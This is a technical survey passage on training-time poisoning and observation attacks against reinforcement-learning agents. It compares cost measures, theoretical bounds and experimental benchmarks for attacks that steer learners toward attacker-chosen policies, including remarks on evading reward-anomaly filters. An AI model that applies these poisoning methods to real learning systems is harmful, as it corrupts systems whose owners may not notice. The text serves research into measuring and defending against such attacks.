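When the attacker sets a limit in advance, a smaller limit makes an attack more efficient only if the damage stays the same. An attacker with a copy of the victim can also run queries and training in private, so the victim's owner may not notice either.

Liu and Lai use "cost" for the number of actions the attacker changes and "loss" for the number of steps on which the agent departs from the target policy. Their exchange attack shows why they need both measures. In the three-action example, the exchange attack and the strongest α-portion attack have the same limit on loss, 500 steps in 10,000, but the exchange attack can require replacing 9,500 or more actions, while the α-portion attack requires replacing at most 500.

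Even when two attacks are measured in the same unit, which one is larger can depend on how the changes to the inputs are combined. Suppose one attacker changes all 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent by 0.001, and another changes a single input by 1. The first attack is a thousand times smaller if we compare the largest change to any input, but 28 times larger if we compare the sum of the changes.

A unit can also leave out part of the tampering. Researchers describe Daze by the share of steps that contain its trigger, which was 0.3% in most of the Atari tests. That share leaves out the eight steps of random actions that Daze forces each time the agent responds wrongly to the trigger. Early in training, when most responses are wrong, these could affect up to another 2.4% of steps.

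### 500 actions or 400 units of reward

In the three-action example, the mean rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the target is the middle action. Against a learner whose total regret is 200, an attacker who replaces actions needs at most 500 replacements. An attacker who instead lowers the best action's reward to 0.1 removes at most 400 units of reward in total.

The implied rate of 0.8 units of reward per replaced action holds only for this example. If the best action had a mean reward of 0.6, the first attacker would still need up to 500 replacements, while the second would need at most 0.5 × 500 = 250 units. Recording the same rewards in pence rather than pounds would multiply the second attacker's total by 100 and leave the first attacker's unchanged.

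The rate also doesn't show which attack is easier to carry out. For example, a seller who can post fake reviews may be able to change thousands of rewards but not a single action.

The choice of unit can also reverse the ranking of two attacks on the same channel. If the attacker lowers the best action's reward by c, the target action's reward exceeds it by c − 0.4. The learner can then choose the best action at most 200/(c − 0.4) times, so the total change in reward is at most 200c/(c − 0.4).

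| Size of each cut | Most rewards changed | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 500 | 400 |
| 2.4 | 100 | 240 |

An attacker trying to avoid a filter for unusual rewards would choose the first row, and one trying to minimize the total change would choose the last. These figures hold only if the learner's regret stays at 200, which is less plausible for large cuts because regret usually grows with the range of rewards.

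In one case, the same attack is best whichever measure is used. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* considers an informed attacker who does not change the rewards for target actions and wants the target policy to outperform the alternatives by a fixed margin. One set of reward cuts is the smallest possible for every action in every state, so it is the best solution whether the attacker minimises the largest cut, the sum of the cuts or the sum of their squares. The attacker still has to choose the margin, which differs between the rows of the table above.

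The same paper combines two units in a single cost:

$$\text{Cost}=\frac{1}{LT}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\big|r_t^{(l)}-\hat r_t^{(l)}\big|+\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\big[a_t^{(l)}\ne\pi^\dagger(s_t^{(l)})\big]\Big)$$

Here λ converts each step off the target policy into units of reward. Nothing in the environment determines its value. Suppose one attack changes rewards by 100 units in total and leaves 1,000 steps off target, while another changes them by 400 and leaves 500. The first has the lower weighted sum if λ is below 0.6, and the second does if λ is above 0.6.

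Xu and Singh avoid having to weight different measures against each other by reporting three numbers separately: the average distance from the target action, the total change in reward and the largest single change. This is more honest than reporting a single score, but readers can rank two attacks only when one is at least as good as the other on all three.

### Putting numbers into the bounds

Theorems about attack cost seem to offer a firmer basis for ranking, at least when they use the same unit. LCB-H and LCBT both count replaced actions. Each has a bound with one term for the learner's regret and another for the attacker's search for the worst action. Without constants or the minimum gap, the search terms are

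$$SAH^4\log(SAT)\quad\text{for LCB-H},\qquad MH^3K^E\log(MT)\quad\text{for LCBT}.$$

In a small problem with 20 states, four actions, ten steps per episode and a million steps in total, the search term for LCB-H is 20 × 4 × 10⁴ × 18.2, or about 15 million. But the attacker can replace only one action per step, so it can make at most a million replacements.

LCBT's bound has the same problem in the three tasks on which Luo and colleagues tested it. All three have ten steps per episode. In the slider task, the attacker divided the states into 16 regions, the run lasted 300,000 steps, and the exponent E was 1/3. The table gives the formula's result for each task's published settings.

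| Setting | Total steps | Search term | Search term divided by steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCB-H, 20 states and 4 actions | 1 million | 15 million | 15 |
| LCBT, slider | 300,000 | 7.6 million | 25 |
| LCBT, vehicle in two dimensions | 1 million | 470 million | 470 |
| LCBT, vehicle in five dimensions | 1 million | 5.5 trillion | 5.5 million |

The value in the last row is so large mainly because the attacker divided each of the five dimensions into nine parts, which gives 59,049 regions. A run of a million steps visits each region about 17 times on average, which leaves little data for finding the worst action in each one. LCBT still achieved 97% agreement with the target policy when attacking TD3 in this setting, so the bound greatly overstates the difficulty.

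The bounds become informative in longer runs. For the small LCB-H problem, the search term falls below the number of steps after about 17 million steps. With the theorem's real constants, a minimum gap of 0.5 and a guarantee that holds with probability 96%, it does so after about 33 billion. In the slider task, LCBT's term without constants falls below the number of steps after about 60 million steps, which is 200 times the length of the experiment.

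Past that point, the bounds describe how the required tampering grows. If the LCB-H run were a thousand times longer, its search term would rise only from 15 million to 20 million, which is 2% of a billion steps. If the slider run were a thousand times longer, LCBT's term would be about 110 million, or 37% of the steps. The formulas also show what could make an attack require more tampering. For example, doubling the episode length multiplies LCB-H's search term by 16.

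Ranking two attacks by such formulas is still a mistake, because the order depends on the length of the run and the formulas give only upper limits. Suppose LCBT used 20 regions and an exponent of 1/3 on a problem as small as the one above. Its search term would be about 6 million over 100,000 steps, against 13 million for LCB-H, but 220 million over a billion steps, against 20 million. An attack with a loose bound may also need less tampering than one with a tight bound, and a better proof can lower a bound without changing the attack. Liu and Lai expect that a sharper statistical inequality could reduce their bounds, as do Luo and colleagues.

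### Deciding whether a cheap attack exists

An upper bound covers one attack. The test by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues instead determines whether any attack on rewards can teach a given policy in a linear MDP while the total change in reward grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T. It takes the form of a convex program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve reliably:

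$$\begin{aligned}
\epsilon^*=\max_{\epsilon,\,\theta^\dagger}\ \epsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad
&Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\ \ge\ \epsilon+Q_{\theta^\dagger}(s,a),\\
&\langle\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s)),\theta^\dagger_h\rangle=\langle\phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s)),\theta_h\rangle,\\
&\lVert\theta^\dagger_h\rVert_2\le\sqrt d .
\end{aligned}$$

Here φ is the list of d features that describe a state and action, θ contains the true reward weights at each step h of an episode, and θ† contains the attacker's replacements. The first constraint requires each target action to be better than every alternative by at least ε. The second keeps the rewards for target actions unchanged, so there is no attack cost while the learner follows the target policy. Both apply only in states that the target policy visits. The third limits the replacement weights to the size the model allows for true weights. The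 attacker can make the learner adopt the target policy at low attack cost if and only if the largest possible margin, ε*, is positive.

A shop with three offers shows how features can prevent an attack. The first offer is all product X and earns 0.9 on average, the second is all product Y and earns 0.1, and the third is half of each and earns 0.5. These are the rewards from the three-action example, and the attacker again wants the learner to choose the third offer. If the features are the shares of X and Y, the mixed offer's reward is always the average of the other two. The second constraint fixes that average at 0.5, so the other two offers cannot both earn less than 0.5. The largest margin is therefore zero, so no low-cost attack exists.

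If each offer had its own feature, the attacker could lower the reward for X without changing the rewards for the others. It could then teach the learner as easily as before by changing at most 400 units of reward.

### Both directions of the proof

The proof that a positive margin is enough follows the argument for the α-portion attack, with ε* as the learner's loss for each departure from the target policy. At each departure, the attacker replaces the reward with the one that θ† gives. Each change has a fixed maximum size, so the total change grows no faster than the learner's regret.

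The other direction requires a learner that, when the margin is negative, resists every attack whose average change per episode shrinks towards zero. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, which estimates the weights by least squares and adds a bonus for actions it is uncertain about. Suppose such an attack did make this learner follow the target policy in nearly every episode. The learner would then visit every state on the target policy's path in a fixed share of episodes, and because the average change shrinks towards zero, its value estimates along that path would approach the true values. Since the learner keeps choosing the target actions, its estimated weights must give them values at least as high as those of the alternatives. The proof uses those weights to construct a solution to the program with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts the assumption that the largest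 margin is negative.

The same reasoning explains why a tie isn't enough in the shop. The more often the learner chooses the mixed offer, the more evidence it has that X and Y average 0.5. It must then rate at least one of them as highly as the mix. Under the theorem, an attack with a margin of exactly zero fails because a successful attack has to make the target strictly better.

The resistant learner is a modified version of LSVI-UCB, although the paper's introduction calls it "vanilla LSVI-UCB". The original algorithm fixes its regularisation penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero, at 1. The proof instead uses a penalty that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so that the weights satisfy the third constraint. The modified learner's average regret still tends to zero, but its total regret bound grows as T^(3/4), faster than the usual √T.

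A negative verdict also doesn't protect every learner. It means that no low-cost attack works on *all* no-regret learners. A learner that ignored the features and estimated the shop's three offers separately could still learn to choose the mix, so a developer relying on the verdict has to check which learner the proof covers.

### Testing the verdict on simulated robots

For nonlinear tasks, the team made its linear approximations with CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to produce suitable features. The team stopped some training runs early and adjusted settings by hand until it had enough vulnerable and robust approximations of each task. An attacker with full knowledge of each approximation then attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes.

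The team used two signs of success. The first was that the attacker's changes accumulated more slowly over time, judged by whether a straight line fitted to the total change over the first 500 episodes lay, on balance, above the later totals. The second was behaviour, such as a negative average speed for the robot that was supposed to run backwards. The table shows how often each sign matched the verdict.

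| Task | Vulnerable: spending slowed | Vulnerable: target behaviour appeared | Robust: spending did not slow | Robust: target behaviour did not appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The agreement is impressive, but both signs are crude. An attacker that spent one unit per episode for 500 episodes and 0.9 units in every later episode would pass the spending test, although its total cost would keep growing in proportion to time. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid to reach a gift, the behavioural sign was that the agent didn't reach the gift, so an agent that had learned nothing would also count as a success for the attacker.

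The verdict can also be unreliable when the margin is small. In a separate test, the team generated linear MDPs with 20 states and five actions and added random noise to their reward weights. At the highest noise level, the verdict stayed the same in at least 98% of cases whose margin was more than 0.1 from zero, but in only 60% of those closer to zero. Noise in the transitions never changed the verdict, but even small noise in the features often did, because the features appear directly in the program's constraints.

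### What the "black-box" attacker receives

This sensitivity matters for the black-box attack by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues because the theorem that bounds its cost assumes the attacker already knows the features, the target policy, and a set of states that the learner cannot leave. The attacker has to estimate only the rewards and how actions affect later steps.

In the description of the experiments, however, the black-box attacker must also estimate the features. The theorem doesn't cover that attacker, and errors in the features are the most likely to reverse the conclusion. The percentages in the table above come from the attacker with full knowledge, so they don't show how well the black-box attacker would do.

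The theorem also assumes that the first stage of the attack succeeds in time, and that the learner recovers from the corrupted data at a certain rate. Even then, its bound is very loose for problems of ordinary size. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is

$$d^{3/2}H^{5/2}S\,T^{3/4}.$$

With ten features, ten steps per episode, 20 states and 20,000 episodes, this comes to about 340 million units of reward. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker who changed every reward as much as possible would alter the rewards by at most 200,000 units in total.

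### The same attack with another target

A cost figure applies to a particular combination of attack, learner, environment and target. In the shop, whether a low-cost attack existed depended only on how the offers were described. In the robot tasks, the same task and target policy could allow a low-cost attack or not, depending on the features that CTRL happened to learn.

The choice of target matters just as much. If the target in the three-action example were worth 0.2 instead of 0.5, its lead over the worst action would shrink from 0.4 to 0.1, and the limit for an informed attacker who replaces actions would rise from 500 replacements to 2,000. Changing the environment can have the same effect, even when the attack and the learner stay the same. If the target were still worth 0.5 but the worst action were worth 0.4 instead of 0.1, the limit would also be 2,000.

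## Running attacks against each other in experiments

Since bounds can't rank the six attacks in Luo and colleagues' table, the obvious alternative is to run them on the same victim. The papers the table draws on seldom do this. Most compare an attack with simpler or better-informed versions of itself. Those comparisons don't show which of the six attacks is best.

### What the baselines establish

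Luo and colleagues compared LCBT with no attack and with the oracle attack, which always substitutes the true worst action. The oracle attack has the same goal as LCBT, uses the same channel and attacks the same learners, so the comparison measures how much less effective LCBT is because it doesn't know the MDP. Their appendix adds a third task but no other attacks, so the experiments don't show whether LCBT is better than any competing attack.

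Even that loss is hard to measure precisely. At the first measurement against TD3 in the five-dimensional task, LCBT reached 97.0% agreement with the target policy, while the oracle, which knows the MDP, reached 95.9%. Knowing the MDP is unlikely to have made the attack worse, so differences of about one percentage point are probably due to chance. The published tables give no measure of spread.

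An attack that replaces every unacceptable action with a random one would have been a useful extra comparison. It would fail in the three-action example, because the three actions are worth 0.5 on average, the same as the target. In the vehicle tasks, however, the target policy drives as close to the centre as it can without entering the circle, and a random move is usually worse than that. Random replacement might therefore work there without any search for the worst action, so a test is needed to show how much LCBT's tree adds.

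VA2C-P was another possible attack to compare against. It handles continuous actions and target policies, and it works against PPO, one of the learners in the slider task.

When Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P, they knew of no earlier attack that poisoned deep policy-gradient learners, so in the experiments on lowering reward they compared it only with no attack, a random attacker and a version of itself with random timing. These comparisons show what each part of the method contributes, but not how the method ranks against a competing attack.

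For teaching a target policy, the VA2C-P paper compares its attack with Behzadan and Munir's attack on DQN. It gives that attack the learner's weights, which the original attacker lacked, to make it a stronger opponent. Even with the weights, the attack is unsuited to learners that pick their actions at random, so its failure is little evidence of how VA2C-P would fare against an attack designed for them.

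Lee and colleagues also compared LAS with MAS, a simpler attack from the same paper. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes LAS as more lethal than MAS. That is a fair summary of the results at equal budgets, but LAS also had a copy of the environment, which must be in the same state as the real one at every step. MAS needs no such copy, so the extra damage from LAS requires more access.

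### Changing one kind of knowledge at a time

An experiment can isolate one property of an attack only if the other conditions stay the same.

| Condition | Example of a difference that confuses the result |
|---|---|
| Goal | LAS lowers reward and LCBT teaches a policy, so neither attack's score measures the other's success |
| Channel | An attacker who controls rewards and actions can do better than a fully informed one who controls only actions |
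| Budget | FAA could change each reward by up to 1, and the non-adaptive attack by up to 0.2 |
| Victim | In the two-dimensional vehicle task, LCBT reached 99% agreement against TD3 but 73% against DDPG |
| Attacker's practice | PA-AD trained on 25 times as many interactions as SEBA |
| Tuning | A team may try hundreds of settings for its own attack and only the default settings for an older one |

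To measure how much seeing the learner's weights helps a VA2C-P attacker, a researcher could run three versions of the attacker against PPO learners in the same environment. All three would know the algorithm and its settings, see every batch of experience, and be allowed to change rewards by the same amount in 30 of 100 rounds. The first would copy the learner's weights before every round. The second would start with a random network and update it on the learner's data. The third would copy the weights once, at the start, and then rely on its own updates. If the third did as much damage as the first, a single leak of the weights would be almost as dangerous as constant access to them.

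Sun and colleagues compared their white-box and black-box attackers using a design close to this one, but they did not include an attacker who sees the weights only once. The experiment proposed here would also need many repetitions, because training runs differ even without an attack; Sun and colleagues averaged over ten repetitions.

But giving every attacker the same method can hide part of the benefit of knowledge, as it did when Liu and Lai restricted their informed attacker to LCB-H's settings. A second experiment should let each attacker use the best method for what it knows, with the same number of trial runs for choosing settings. This would measure how much knowledge helps an attacker, rather than how much it improves one method.

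### A shared library for attacks on observations

*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, June 2026), an open-source library, makes some of these conditions easier to control. It divides an experiment into four interchangeable parts: a policy, an attack, a defence and a metric. At each step, the attack alters the observation, the defence tries to repair it, and the policy chooses an action. A researcher can swap one attack for another while keeping the same agent, budgets and random seeds.

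The library includes three attacks: FGSM, PGD and JSMA. All three use the policy's gradients at test time. JSMA changes only the most influential inputs, two at a time by default. Mohan and colleagues leave black-box attacks to future work.

The RoAd-RL library has no training-time attacks. Every attack must take an observation and return an altered one, so the library doesn't support attacks on rewards, actions or training records. It would have to be changed to run any of the six attacks in Luo and colleagues' table.

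Mohan and colleagues tested DQN, PPO and SAC agents on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and on a simulated motorway. They ran 600 episodes for each combination of agent, attack and defence, spread over five limits on the disturbance, from 0 to 0.05. Their score summarises all five:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{\int_0^{0.05}J(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{0.05\,J_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here J(ε) is the average reward at limit ε, and J_clean is the reward without an attack or defence. A score of 1 means the attack did no harm on average. The table gives scores for undefended agents.

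| Task | Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| LunarLander | SAC | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 1.28 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Motorway | DQN | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Motorway | SAC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Motorway | PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On LunarLander, FGSM was the strongest attack against DQN and the weakest against SAC. It is odd that FGSM beat PGD against DQN, because PGD with a single full-sized step is the same attack as FGSM, so a well-tuned PGD should do at least as much damage. The default settings may explain the result. PGD takes ten steps, each a tenth of the limit, so an input reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign is reversed on one step, the input ends at 80% of the limit, whereas FGSM always moves it the full distance.

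The same value of ε also means different things for different agents. It limits the change to each input for agents with discrete actions, but the length of the whole disturbance for agents with continuous actions. LunarLander has eight inputs, so the discrete-action rule allows a disturbance up to √8, or about 2.8, times as long. The SAC and DQN rows therefore can't show which agent is more robust.

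Both PPO rows also call for caution. On LunarLander, the PPO agent was hardly better than a random one, and Mohan and colleagues warn that its scores above 1 don't indicate robustness. On the motorway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 with every attack and defence in the results, even with a defence that adds noise. Perhaps this agent does the same thing whatever it sees, which would make it immune to false observations without making it drive well.

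Some defences did more harm than the attacks. For DQN on LunarLander, a detector that replaces suspicious observations lowered the score to about −2. Temporal smoothing, which averages the last three observations, raised SAC's score under PGD on LunarLander from 0.59 to 0.75 but cut SAC's score on the motorway from 1.00 to about 0.54, although Mohan and colleagues describe it as consistently strong. The attacker in these tests doesn't know about the defence, because the library gives the attack access to the policy but not to the defence. An attacker who allowed for the smoothing might do more damage.

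### Training 2,328 attackers for each agent

FGSM and PGD take little compute to run because they need no training. Attacks that learn take much more compute to test properly, as a September 2026 study by Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou shows. The study, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways of training simulated robots to withstand false observations. All eight add a term to the training objective that favours robust policies. Three are existing methods (SA, Radial and WocaR-RL), two combine SA with one of the others, and three are new methods, whose names begin with RaC, that adjust the term's weight during training.

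The attackers came from three families: SA-RL, PA-AD and Robust Sarsa (RS), which trains a critic of the victim and uses it to choose disturbances. Andam and colleagues trained 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 RS attackers from scratch for each victim, because an attacker trained on one victim may miss the weaknesses of another. The total of 2,328 matches 776 combinations of settings with three random seeds each. They report that earlier studies used far fewer, such as 30, 50 or 216.

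Each attack ran for 1,000 episodes. This many are needed because the lowest average score among hundreds of attackers is partly due to chance. For some of the walking robots, scores had a standard deviation of about 2,000 across episodes. If 1,296 attackers were equally good, the lowest average would still fall roughly 200 points below the true value with 1,000 episodes each, and more than 900 points below it with 50.

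Testing all eight methods took about 11,056 CPU-hours in one environment, or 15 months on one processor, and about 33,000 CPU-hours across all three. These figures exclude training the robots and the tests used to select them.

The table shows the results for Walker2d, a two-legged robot.

| Training method | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 |
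| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,800 | 4,444 | 4,470 | 4,466 |
| Radial + SA | 4,588 | 4,134 | 4,118 | 3,977 |
| RaC-SA | 5,763 | 4,858 | 3,866 | 4,339 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 |
| SA | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |

No attack was strongest in every case. Across the three environments, RS lowered the score most in 13 of 24 cases, SA-RL in eight and PA-AD in three, although many of the differences were tiny. RS led even though Andam and colleagues had already used 40 RS attackers to screen out weak robots. PA-AD beat SA-RL in most of the tests in its own paper, but here SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD in 15 of 24 cases, with fewer than half as many attempts. Both sets of results can be right, because the victims here, unlike those in PA-AD's paper, had all trained for robustness.

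The choice of attack also changes which defence looks best. On Walker2d, RaC-SA ranks first by a few points when tested only against RS, but fourth when tested against all three attack families.

### How too little tuning misleads

In the PA-AD paper's tests on a two-legged robot, one of 216 SA-RL attackers brought the score below 2,000, compared with about a fifth of the PA-AD attackers. A tester who picked ten settings at random would have about a 5% chance (10/216) of finding an SA-RL attacker that strong, and about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) with PA-AD.

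With so few attempts, the robot would usually look robust to SA-RL, and SA-RL would look far weaker than it is. Both errors can happen without dishonesty, because a team knows its own attack well and has more reason to keep adjusting it than to adjust a rival's attack or an attack on its own defence.

Ease of tuning is still an advantage, especially for an attacker who can make only a few attempts. Researchers could show this advantage by reporting the greatest damage found after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, instead of only the best result overall.

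### Ordering attacks by dominance

A more cautious way to order attacks is by dominance. One attack dominates another if it achieves the same goal at least as well, needs no knowledge or access that the other doesn't need, uses no more resources, measured in the same unit, and is better in at least one of these respects. Two attacks remain unordered if each has an advantage over the other.

Some pairs meet this standard. Liu and Lai's exchange attack and α-portion attack both require knowledge of the MDP, replace actions and aim at a target policy. The α-portion attack has a much lower attack cost, so it dominates the exchange attack for every target with a positive minimum gap. For the worst possible policy, the gap is zero and only the exchange attack works.

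The six attacks in Luo and colleagues' table form 15 pairs, and none of the pairs meets the standard.

| Pairs | Number | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Query-based attack and each of the other five | 5 | Only the query-based attack steers the victim to a target state |
| LAS and LCB-H, d-portion, VA2C-P or LCBT | 4 | LAS disturbs a trained policy, while the others change what a learner learns |
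| VA2C-P and LCB-H, d-portion or LCBT | 3 | VA2C-P needs the learner's algorithm and measures its budget in poisoned rounds |
| d-portion and LCB-H or LCBT | 2 | d-portion needs the MDP, and its bound covers several agents |
| LCB-H and LCBT | 1 | LCB-H needs finite lists of states and actions, while LCBT is for continuous ones |

VA2C-P and the attacks that replace actions can produce the same training record, but the attackers have different information and run different risks of detection. Sun and colleagues point out that changing "left" to "right" in a record has the same effect as waiting until the learner chooses "right" and secretly executing "left". In both cases the learner attributes the result of going left to "right". But an attacker who edits records already knows how the episode turned out, while one who replaces actions has to decide in advance. Sun and colleagues also note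 that a learner can easily detect a change to its own recorded actions.

LCB-H and LCBT come closest to being comparable. Both push the learner toward a target policy, neither requires knowledge of the MDP or the learner's algorithm, and both are measured by the number of actions they replace. LCB-H's bound multiplies the learner's regret by a factor of H. LCBT's bound lacks this factor because LCBT executes its candidate for the worst action every time the learner departs from the target policy, but this also makes its value estimates poorer.

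Their exploration terms also differ, since LCBT's grows faster over time as its tree adds nodes. With only a few actions, the tree would stop growing once each leaf held one action. A researcher could test both attacks on a continuous task by dividing its actions into a grid, but the grid would affect the result. With ten values per dimension, a task with five action dimensions has 100,000 actions, and LCB-H would have to estimate each one separately in every state.

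Two attacks that require the same knowledge may still not be comparable. The reward attacks by Xu and colleagues need as little knowledge of the environment and the learner as LCBT does, but they have a different goal and use a different channel.

### When a rough ranking is good enough

A rough ranking of attacks can help someone who has to test an agent soon decide where to start. They can't wait for a perfect ranking, and strict dominance gives them almost no guidance. Some differences between attacks are also too large to explain easily by tuning. In Pong, for example, random noise left an agent's score at 21, the best possible, while PA-AD reduced it to −21, the worst.

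In the September 2026 results, a tester with little computing power who used only RS, the family that was most often strongest, would have needed about an eighth of the computing time. In 21 of the 24 cases, the score under RS was within 500 points of the lowest score from any family. In the other three, which all involved the new RaC methods, it was about 1,000 points above the lowest. Starting with RS would have been a sensible use of limited time for most of these robots, but a team that used only RS would have overrated some of its defences.
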